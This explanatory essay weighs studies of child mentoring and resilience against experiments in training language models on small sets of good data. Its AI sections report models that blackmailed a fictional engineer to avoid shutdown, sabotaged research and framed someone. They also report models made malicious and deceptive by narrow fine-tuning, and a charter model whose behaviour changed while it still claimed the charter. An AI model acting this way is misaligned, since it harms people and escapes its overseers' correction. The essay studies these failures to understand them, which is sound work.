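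The idea is plausible and has shaped how programmes work, but the lottery decided only who was offered a mentor, not how long the mentor stayed. Suppose, with invented figures, that mentoring does nothing at all. Of 100 matched children, 30 are having a terrible year, and their self-worth is half a standard deviation lower than that of the rest. Half of these 30 lose their mentor within three months because they miss meetings or pick fights, and so do 7 of the other 70. On average, the children with short matches will then score about 0.19 standard deviations below the waiting list, and those with longer matches about 0.05 above it. Mentoring would appear to harm the first group and help the second, even though it had no effect on either.

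Grossman and Rhodes tried to correct for this statistically and still found harm from the shortest matches. The correction can only be as good as the information about why the matches ended.

A cleaner test may be possible, because some matches end for reasons unrelated to the child. In the newer trial, 18.8% of the matches that closed did so mainly because the volunteer moved, 15.9% because the volunteer ran out of time, and only 6.9% because the child lost interest. Researchers could compare children whose mentor moved away after two months with children whose mentor moved away after two years. Moves suit this comparison better than lack of time, because a volunteer who is tired of a difficult child may claim to be busy but is unlikely to change city for that reason.

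Children who never get the mentor they were promised may be harmed too. In a trial of a violence-prevention programme that included Big Brothers Big Sisters mentoring, children left unmatched seem to have become more aggressive than similar children in the control group. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with short matches. If the harm is real, an agency that enrols more children than it has volunteers for is harming some of them.

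### From 50th to 58th

In 2019, Elizabeth Raposa and her colleagues pooled 70 studies of one-to-one mentoring, covering 25,286 children with an average age of 12. The average effect size was 0.21. If 100 children without mentors were ranked from the one doing worst to the one doing best, a mentor would move a child from about 50th place to about 58th. By the same conversion, foster care in Bucharest moved the average child to about 73rd for signs of reactive attachment disorder.

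Two earlier meta-analyses led by DuBois found effects between 0.18 and 0.21, so programmes don't seem to have become more effective in two decades. Many of the pooled studies were not randomised, and some tested programmes that offered other help besides a mentor, so 0.21 is not a pure estimate of the effect of an extra adult. Youth Today also reports a meta-analysis in which mentoring helped children less than students and young employees.

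Mentoring can be worth its cost even when its effects are small. By one estimate, a match costs about $1,400 in its first month and $100 a month after that, or roughly $3,800 for 25 months. If the families' reports in the newer trial are accurate, the charity spent around $20,000 for each teenager it kept from frequent drinking, drug use or vaping, and that money also paid for the other benefits.

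DuBois's 2002 meta-analysis offers some support for buffering, since children from disadvantaged surroundings seemed to benefit most from mentoring. For children with problems of their own, such as behavioural difficulties, results varied widely, and badly run programmes may have made some of them worse.

### Why the effects are small

One explanation is that a relationship with one extra adult doesn't matter much. The other is that programmes seldom create the stable, caring relationship the claim is about. Werner's resilient children had grandparents and older siblings who lived with them or nearby for years. A Big Brother is a stranger picked by an agency, who visits a few times a month and has usually left after two years. Bell and Petkova estimate that a mentor spends about 220 hours with a child in total, about 3% of the time an average parent does.

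The second explanation is clearly partly right, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If the average benefit was 0.2 standard deviations, about the pooled figure, and only the 68% of children who got a mentor in the newer trial benefited, their gain was 0.29. About 60% of the mentored children who answered the question rated their closeness to the mentor at 8 or more out of 10. If only these children benefited, their gain was about 0.49, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to the 69th, compared with the 58th for a gain of 0.2. That is a good deal larger but still modest, and it assumes that less close matches had no benefit.

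An average gain of 0.2 standard deviations could also come from large gains by a few children. If one child in five gained a full standard deviation and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.2. The mentored group's scores would then be about 8% more spread out than the control group's, which researchers could check with data from existing trials.

Trials of programmes that ask more of the adult could also help tell the explanations apart. Friends of the Children, an American charity, pays its mentors and commits to each child for about twelve years, roughly six times as long as the average mentored child in the newer trial had a Big. If the relationship matters but volunteers don't provide enough of it, such a programme should have much larger effects. But it also differs in pay, training and the child's age at the start, so a large effect would not show that the extra time was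 the reason.

Paying mentors does not guarantee better outcomes. In the Quantum Opportunity Program, low-performing pupils received mentoring from paid staff along with other kinds of help. The pupils finished high school sooner and were more likely to go on to further study, but the programme had almost no long-run effect on employment, and one analysis found that arrests had increased. Another programme lasted nine months and served 245 teenagers with open child-welfare cases, who are much closer to the children in the original claim. It lowered the share facing court charges, but the difference could be due to chance.

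Court-appointed volunteer advocates, whom American judges assign to abused and neglected children, are an imperfect test of mentoring. An advocate's main job is to find out what a child needs and tell the court, and any friendship is a by-product. Judges may also save advocates for the worst cases, which would make even helpful advocates look ineffective. When a study finds that children with advocates are less likely to return to their parents, the advocate may have slowed the case down, the family may have had more serious problems, or the advocate may have rightly told the judge that the home was unsafe.

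Some evidence also suggests that programmes aimed at a specific problem do better than those that offer only friendship. Neither explanation fully accounts for this. Some of the benefit may come from teaching or treatment, which a child could get from an adult without being especially close to them.

The biggest gap in these trials is that they included few children without a caring adult, the group the claim is about. A parent or guardian had to apply, attend an interview and agree to the lottery, so nearly every child already had an adult who was trying to help. In the newer trial, about 60% of the children also said at the start that they had a very important adult in their lives other than a parent. For most children, the mentor was therefore a second or third caring adult.

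## AI training experiments with small amounts of good data

Researchers have far more control over a language model's training text than over a child's upbringing, and they can train the same model twice, changing only that text.

A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are used to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, a program goes through the training text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way. It also learns to continue the text of bullies, swindlers and murderous robots in science fiction, because the web contains those too. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure, usually on questions paired with good answers, which changes the kind of text the model produces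 by default. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

### A thousand good examples

In 2023 developers often fine-tuned models on millions of examples. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000, or about 750,000 tokens. Zhou, Liu and colleagues took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, choosing answers that read like those of a helpful assistant, and wrote most of the others themselves.

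Human raters compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. They rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style of answer to give. If so, a thousand examples are enough because the model has very little left to learn. Quality also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale when fine-tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones.

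In 13 of the thousand examples, the assistant refused all or part of a harmful request. The finished model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou's group reported no figure for the same model without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much they contributed. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of safe responses could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

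### Good text during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it is better to correct a model early or late. They trained tiny models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, such as insults and threats, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text later, they started the model off with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

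They then used the same markers to fine-tune models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. Even after fine-tuning on 1.6 billion tokens, about half the size of the pretraining set, a model was much more toxic than one trained with the markers from the start. This suggests that late correction works much less well than early correction. But the model was about 500 times smaller than LIMA, and labelling every sentence is a large intervention.

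Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed a much smaller share of the data. They suspected that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which concerns machines that lie or seize power. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model they added documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well, and for another they added documents in which the AI behaved badly. Other AI models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories.

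The researchers measured the effect with 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful course of action, and counted how often each model picked the harmful one. The table gives the results before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, minus most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
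| Ordinary, plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had nearly as large an effect on scenarios that they did not cover, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. Adding them also had a larger effect than removing text about AI. But a model that picked at random would score 50%, and the ordinary model scored 45%, which suggests that it had hardly any preference either way and may have been easy to influence.

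The benefit lasted through post-training, which was the same for all the models. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents didn't have to come early in pretraining. In a comparison of timing, adding 500 million tokens of them at the end, less than 0.1% of all pretraining tokens, led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training. Spreading about ten times as many throughout pretraining led to a rate of 13.2%.

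The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They made up only 1% of the data, but that was 5.5 billion tokens, more than the entire training data of Korbak's models.

Oddly, after post-training, the model that had seen documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for toxicity. Models that saw more toxic text in pretraining produced more of it at first, but post-training removed it more easily. These models represented toxicity more separately from other features of text, which probably allowed training to suppress it without disturbing much else. The advantage can shrink with too much toxic text, and it depends on correcting the model afterwards.

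### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write computer code with security flaws. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Small amounts of training data, whether harmful or good, can have large effects on a model's behaviour.

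Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the flaws themselves were not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that someone who puts security flaws into a user's code without telling them is probably malicious, and that the model learned to write like such a person on other subjects too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this explanation by comparing models' internal activity before and after the bad fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into separate patterns, and found several patterns that corresponded to a misaligned persona. One of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour.

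This is the clearest case of a little good data undoing the effect of bad data, but I think the starting point made it easier. The model had learned from a vast range of ordinary text before it saw the bad examples. Those examples seem mostly to have strengthened an existing pattern, so the good examples only had to weaken it again. A few hundred good examples might not be enough for a model that had never learned to behave well.

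Good data has been less successful at preventing this kind of damage. Tice and colleagues found that including documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining did not protect a model against emergent misalignment later.

The patterns Wang's group described also exist in other companies' models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) covers four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adjusting single patterns raised misalignment rates in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. The researchers traced these patterns to web documents about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The form of a text therefore seems to matter as well as its content.

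According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that open models appear far less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o.

### Teaching reasons and principles

In tests that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

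| Extra fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training an AI on the right actions in near copies of the tests barely helped, but training it on answers that also gave good reasons helped far more. In the most efficient data, which was quite unlike the tests, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

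The quality of those 3 million tokens mattered. In the last step of making them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra data. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting itself, so it could already produce such answers when prompted. The training seems mainly to have made them the default, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, though here it changed conduct as well as style.

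Kutasov's group also trained models on documents before fine-tuning, a stage many researchers call midtraining. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which improved the model further. But a model that still blackmails someone in about one test in five is not safe, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

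These are a company's results on its own model. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is something like an outside check, because the team adapted the same methods to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote example conversations in which the model showed the traits they wanted. Training on these conversations improved results on all four safety tests, by amounts ranging from mild to significant. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations, since the examples were single exchanges and the tests involved long conversations or using software tools.

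Documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations. But the team worked for many weeks without getting good results from them, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Some models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The Google team also found that training on a small, chosen set of examples can have unintended effects. The researchers had written examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but after training on them the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". This risk is probably greater in a small set on one theme, because there is less other material to balance it.

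In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Results improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training did not cover, and held up under deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Good behaviour, like bad, can therefore spread well beyond the training examples.

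### How later training can undo the good

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is less encouraging. The company trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

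On multiple-choice questions like Tice's, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice had found. In more realistic conversations, both copies that had seen documents about AI did at least as well as the copy that had seen none, and the good documents had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. When the models carried out tasks with software tools, their average results did not differ significantly.

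If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the benefit cannot come from the example they set. OpenAI suggested that both sets made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, so that it learned good behaviour more readily from later training. This would also fit the findings on toxic text. Anthropic's better results may be due to its documents, which described Claude's own character and the reasons behind it, and to the training in good conduct that followed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about other AIs and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

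Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training overrides good documents. Their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, had to assign crews to voyages in an invented world of sea trade. They trained one copy on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two principles led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the principles conflicted. They repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the opposite principle.

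| Principle in the documents | Followed it after neutral examples | Followed it after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Baines and colleagues give the size of the contrary examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either figure, the documents contained more than 2,000 times as much text. The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

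The 164 examples had so much influence because the other 8,028 fitted both principles equally well. As a rough illustration, suppose the documents in effect leave the model with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a good dispatcher follows the charter. Suppose also that a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the profitable crew by mistake 1% of the time, while a profit-seeker picks it 99% of the time. One example of a dispatcher picking the profitable crew then divides the odds by 99, to about 10 to 1, and a second makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of profit. Training does not literally work like this, but the calculation shows why the number of examples that bear on a question can matter more than the total.

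A few good examples can also change a model's behavior. The model trained on 190 million tokens about profit was then trained on 164 examples of fairness, which roughly halved its profit-seeking. The effect was weaker than in the other direction, perhaps because choosing the cheapest crew is easier to learn than following a charter with seven clauses.

The same researchers tested whether documents could teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. The charter model's documents covered all seven clauses, but its examples demonstrated only five. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of these experiments had only one run per condition, and an invented trading world is much simpler than the settings where companies use their models. Still,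 the results fit the Google team's observation that a model can learn a principle without reliably following it.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that the effects of fine-tuning may be fragile because further training worsens a model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. As an invented example, if pretraining used a trillion tokens and fine-tuning a billion, and the loss of fit were exactly inversely proportional to dataset size, the model would lose what it learned in fine-tuning a thousand times faster, and its behaviour would drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. The paper reports that this drift was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

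Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and in unfamiliar situations the model seemed to act the way an AI would in a dramatic story, based on its pretraining text. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. If this is right, good text in pretraining should have a more lasting effect than good text added afterwards. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through harmless further training, though only in a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

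### Small models and commercial ones

Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip. A large commercial model would need far more, which is one reason the evidence on adding or labelling good text throughout pretraining comes from small models. Nobody has shown that 1% good text would have the same effect on a large model. OpenAI's experiment did not test this, because it added the documents only after pretraining.

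The evidence on fine-tuning is stronger for commercial models. Small sets of good conversations improved Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o. Training on similarly small sets of documents worked for Claude and on most of the Gemini tests, but had little lasting effect in OpenAI's experiment.

Experiments on small models can underestimate or overestimate how well training will work on larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that documents did not change the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters, whatever the amount, although they clearly affected larger models. But larger models may drift back towards their pretrained behaviour more strongly.

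All these companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic has applied its methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues wrote that they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow.

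## When a little good guidance can outweigh a mostly poor environment

A small amount of good data can sometimes change a language model's behaviour a great deal. A child who does well because of one teacher seems similar, but how similar depends on how large a part the teacher played in the child's life and how the teacher's influence worked.

### How much of a childhood one adult fills

A child who sleeps nine hours a night is awake for about 5,475 hours a year. In the 1995 trial of Big Brothers Big Sisters, mentors and children met about three times a month for four hours each time, or about 144 hours a year. The other rows of the table are illustrative examples.

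| Adult | Hours a year | Share of waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor who visits once a month for 90 minutes | 18 | 0.3% |
| Mentor in the 1995 trial | 144 | 2.6% |
| Class teacher, six hours on 180 days | 1,080 | 20% |
| Live-in grandmother, eight hours a day | 2,920 | 53% |

The teacher's 20% overstates how much attention each child gets, because she shares her time among the class. If she divides her attention evenly among 25 children, each gets about 43 hours a year.

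"Small" describes the guidance of assigned mentors, and probably of most coaches and neighbours, but it doesn't fit many of the adults in the Kauai study. Werner did not report how many hours they spent with the children, but the people who stood in for parents included grandparents, older siblings and regular babysitters. She also wrote that few of the resilient children had been through a long separation from their main caregiver in their first year. A grandmother who brings up a child is most of that child's environment, whatever the parents are like. The Bucharest foster parents and the women on the Iowa ward were also most of the environment of the children they cared for.

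The largest benefits in the research on children come from adults like these. Mentors who are with a child 2 or 3% of the time have an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The main exception is school mentors, who seem to raise college attendance by around 10 percentage points, though they presumably don't spend much more time with a pupil than volunteers do.

Hours of attention may be a better measure than waking hours, though. A neglected girl may be ignored for most of the day. If she gets half an hour a day of an adult's full and friendly attention, or about 183 hours a year, a mentor who adds 144 hours supplies 44% of the new total. For a girl whose parents give her three hours a day, the same mentor would supply only 12%. The mentoring trials mostly enrolled children whose parents were already trying to help, so they may be a poor guide to what the visits would do for the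 neglected girl.

The model experiments have the same problem. Tice's good documents made up 1% of the pretraining text, but they all showed an AI facing a high-stakes choice. That subject is rare on the web, so they probably made up far more than 1% of the text about it.

### Counterweights and calm

In Harvard's picture of a scale, a small amount of good guidance has a small effect. If a mentor's 144 hours a year were good and the other 5,331 waking hours were all bad, each good hour would have to weigh as much as 37 bad ones to balance the scale. Few childhoods are that bleak, but when good hours are a few per cent of the total, they can outweigh the rest only if each counts for much more than a bad one.

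A little good guidance can still make the difference for children who are near the threshold for serious problems. Suppose 60 in every 100 children in a very poor district develop such problems, and a mentor improves each child's balance of good and bad influences by 0.2 standard deviations. If these balances follow a bell curve, 52 would then develop problems. In a comfortable district where 10 in 100 have problems, the same mentoring would reduce the number to 7. It would prevent problems for eight children in the poor district and three in the comfortable one, because more children in the poor district are near the threshold.

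The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child also wrote that the pivot can slide. Good experiences that accumulate over the years, and skills such as planning and controlling impulses, shift it so that the same hardship does less damage, though the pivot gets harder to move with age. An adult who spent a few dozen hours teaching a boy to plan ahead could therefore help him long after they had lost touch. But a model in which both the weights and the pivot move can fit nearly any result, so it is hard to test.

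If caring adults help mainly by calming the stress response, the total hours they spend with a child matter less than whether they are there when the child is frightened. If a girl goes through 100 frightening episodes a year, spread evenly over her waking hours, a mentor who is with her for 2.6% of those hours will be present for about three. The true number would be lower, since parents tend to fight at home in the evening and mentors take children out at weekends. A grandmother who lives in the house would be there for many of the episodes.

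The speech experiments offer one way around this, since a parent's help beforehand was enough to calm nine-year-olds. A stranger's help was not, which suggests that a small amount of help from a new mentor would have little effect, at least until the child knows the adult well.

### The first good relationship

The words "at least one" in the council's sentence suggest a threshold, where a first caring adult makes a great difference to a child and a second adds little. If so, a modest amount of care could do a lot for a child who had none before.

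The evidence that a little good guidance can outweigh a mostly poor environment is thin. In Ashton's Welsh survey, having a second supportive adult was associated with almost as large a rise in belonging at school as having a first. On Kauai, the number of adults outside the household whom a boy liked to spend time with predicted how well he did later. If only the first adult mattered, that number should not predict much, unless it mostly separated boys who had no such adult from boys who had at least one.

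However, a threshold would explain why mentoring programmes have modest effects, since few mentors are a child's first caring adult. DuBois and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing how much mentoring helped the 60% of children who already had a very important adult other than a parent with how much it helped the other 40%. A much larger gain among the 40% would be the best evidence yet for the "at least one" claim.

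The threshold could also lie in the depth of the relationship. If a child has to feel sure of an adult before the adult makes any difference, a very small amount of contact does nothing. A charity that asked each volunteer to see six children for an hour a month each would then help none of the children, whereas under the scale model it would do about as much good as if each volunteer saw one child for six hours a month.

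### Whom a child believes

A caring adult might also change how much weight a child gives to what other people say. Preschool children believe some people more than others, which psychologists call selective trust. In a typical experiment, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One gets them right, and the other gets them wrong or says something like "Let me look at that". Both then name an unfamiliar object, and four-year-olds tend to accept the name given by the person who was accurate before.

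Paul Harris and colleagues, in *Cognitive foundations of learning from testimony*, point out that people get much of their knowledge from what others tell them, and that even infants look to well-informed people for information. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) considered whether children keep a rough count of each person's errors and trust whoever makes fewer. As a reason to think small children might be able to do this, they noted that eight-month-olds can already use statistical patterns to find the words in a stream of speech. According to *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, children become more sensitive with age to slight differences in accuracy, and more aware that people may act out of self-interest.

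Reliability can also matter more to children than status. Preschoolers normally believe an adult over another child, but Jaswal and Neely found in 2006 that they believe the child instead if the child has been more reliable. So a more reliable neighbour could in principle come to count for more with a child than a father.

A little good guidance could most easily outweigh a lot of bad if it changes how a child interprets the bad. Suppose a father has told his daughter 100 times that she is stupid, and she treats each remark as weak evidence, 1.1 times as likely if she is stupid as if she is not. Together, the remarks multiply her estimate of the odds that she is stupid by about 14,000. Then a teacher she trusts persuades her that her father says this whenever he has been drinking, whatever she has done. The remarks are now equally likely either way, so she no longer counts them as evidence,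 and one good school report can be enough to convince her that she is not stupid.

Applying the experiments to such a girl is speculative. The experimenters studied how children learn facts, such as the names of objects, what things are for and where someone has hidden them. A child who trusts someone about the name of a tool may not trust her about what kind of person to be. Researchers also disagree about how much reasoning selective trust involves. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe some evidence that children use simple rules of thumb, such as preferring confident speakers, and other evidence that they reason much like adults. If children simply trust whoever sounds confident, a girl might trust her confident father over a hesitant teacher.

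Selective trust does not necessarily lead children to good people. A gang leader who keeps his promises to a boy and is right about which streets are dangerous could earn the same trust as a youth worker. A teacher can change what an insult means to a child, but her explanations cannot relieve hunger or heal a broken arm.

### Refuge and opportunity

Some adults help by changing what happens to the child. Werner borrowed Michael Rutter's list of four ways to improve a vulnerable child's course: reduce the impact of the risk, stop one bad event from leading to others, build self-esteem, and open up opportunities. On Kauai, children whose parents had chronic mental illness escaped the trouble at home by spending time with caring adults elsewhere. When a psychotic or alcoholic parent was hospitalized, grandparents or older siblings sometimes took over and kept daily life going.

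A few hours a day in a safe place can remove a large share of the harm. If a girl's home is frightening for the roughly six hours between the end of school and bedtime, spending three of them at a neighbour's home halves her exposure that day, even if the neighbour isn't especially warm. Over 180 school days, she would spend 540 hours there, or about 10% of her waking year.

Giving a child an opportunity takes even less time. Suppose a counsellor spends 20 hours helping a pupil apply to college, and he goes for four years. Those 20 hours change where he spends about 21,900 waking hours, or more than 1,000 for each hour of help. Werner called adults who play this part "gatekeepers for the future". She also wrote that more than half of school failures at age 10 came from poor reading, and that children who struggled with reading gained a great deal from short periods of extra help from teachers'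 aides and other pupils in the first three grades.

If this is how caring adults work, most children should gain little from a little guidance, while the few who meet the right person just before an important step should gain a lot. The benefits should also show up more in schooling and work than in how supported the child feels. The results for the school mentors fit this, since their pupils more often started college. So do the results for the Iowa infants, whose year or two on the ward may have helped mainly by making adoption possible.

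I think this is the best-supported explanation for how brief guidance can have large effects. In these cases, the guidance gets the child into a better environment, which then produces most of the benefit, rather than outweighing the poor one.

### What a caregiver does that training examples cannot

Developers choose a model's training examples, their number and their order, which no parent or charity can do for a child. A model also cannot attract good examples by being likeable, so the selection problem does not arise.

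A caregiver responds to the child. A teacher who sees that a boy has misunderstood her tries again in other words, while a fine-tuning example stays the same however the model interprets it. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because the training process scores answers the model has produced. But the score depends on what the model wrote, which may be a poor guide to what it has learned. Parents have the same problem. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the example of a child who is caught stealing and punished, and who learns some mixture of lessons that includes not stealing but could easily include not getting caught.

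The timing differs too. A child experiences the good adult and the bad surroundings during the same years, and the bad surroundings continue afterwards. In fine-tuning, the good examples come last unless someone trains the model further. The closest parallel to a girl with a kind teacher and a violent home is probably Tice's experiment, which mixed good documents into ordinary text throughout pretraining. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher models are more like a young adult who leaves a good home for bad company, and 2% of contrary examples was enough to change what most of them did.

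Children also want comfort, company and approval before anyone teaches them to, which gives a caregiver something to work with. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the neuroscientist Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning system that starts out knowing little and a mostly inborn steering system that determines what the learner finds rewarding. In a child, the steering system makes a grandmother's smile rewarding. Pretraining a language model has no equivalent, because it adjusts the model to predict kind and cruel sentences by the same rule and gives kindness no extra weight.

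One possible counterpart to trust in a language model is the marker that Korbak's team put in front of each sentence to show whether it was toxic. A model trained this way learns from the bad text without producing it by default, much as a child can know what her father would say without believing it. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, the researcher Quintin Pope said that such markers amount to a convenient form of prompting, and that a good enough model should respond the same way to a well-written prompt.

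However, the marker leaves out the most interesting part of selective trust, which is that a child has to work out for herself whom to believe. The model only had to learn what the marker meant, because a separate program decided which sentences were good. A closer counterpart would be a model that learns from checkable facts that one source is usually right, then gives that source more weight on questions it cannot check, including questions of conduct. If models do this, developers could get more from a small amount of good text by first establishing its source as reliable. If they don't, they lack a kind of trust that children have, and the amount of good text should matter more for models than the amount of good guidance does for children.

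### Adjustment and good values

Developers want a model that behaves well nearly every time, and the Kauai results are not encouraging. About two thirds of the high-risk children there had serious problems by 18. The other third show that a child can do well despite such a start, but a training method that worked one time in three would be far too unreliable for a company with millions of users.

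The evidence also concerns something slightly different from good values. When Werner's team rated the participants at age 32, they looked at success in school and work, relationships with partners, children, relatives and friends, and satisfaction with life. They counted a criminal record, violence towards a spouse or child, unpaid child support, chronic substance abuse and psychiatric disorders as signs of failure. Some of these criteria are about how a person treats others, but someone who was successful and content while secretly cheating clients would still have been rated highly.

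The closest measure of values was a personality questionnaire at age 18, on which the resilient young people scored as more nurturing, responsible and achievement-oriented than high-risk peers with problems. That is encouraging, but people can describe themselves as responsible without being so. Most other studies of resilience measure symptoms, arrests or schooling. Staying out of trouble is a good outcome for a troubled teenager, but an AI system that does so may only be good at hiding what it does.

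### Who argues from children to AI

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people have always faced the problem of creating intelligent, independent beings who share their values, because they raise children. She thinks AI researchers should study what parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers know about solving it. She says good care gives children a safe place to invent their own goals, and they may end up rejecting their elders' values. This describes bringing up a child well, but it is less clear that people want the same from a powerful machine. Gopnik accepts that truly intelligent systems may need some of that freedom.

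A group of AI safety researchers, including Pope, Alex Turner and David Udell, made a more technical argument in 2022. Their shard theory holds that human values form during a person's life, as simple inborn rewards strengthen some habits of thought over others. They thought it worth finding out how this happens because people are the only known example of general intelligence with human values. Udell argued that parents succeed because they understand how children learn. For example, they can reward behaviour in a five-year-old that they would hate to see in an adult, because they know the child will grow out of it.

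Critics answered that much of parents' success comes without effort, because they pass on half their genes and raise the child in surroundings like their own. They also pointed to studies finding that political and religious values were partly heritable and that the family home explained little of the difference between adults. Like Judith Rich Harris's argument, these studies explain why people differ, not what would happen to a child nobody had brought up.

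Pope did not want to imitate childhood. He told AXRP that current training methods are already much like human learning in the ways that matter, and that researchers lacked the computing power to experiment on training at anything near the scale of a brain. He also thought some human features would be bad to copy. For example, a person can think about moral philosophy and adopt an entirely different morality without showing any outward sign of it. He said a model like GPT-4 changes its parameters only when developers train it on text they can inspect.

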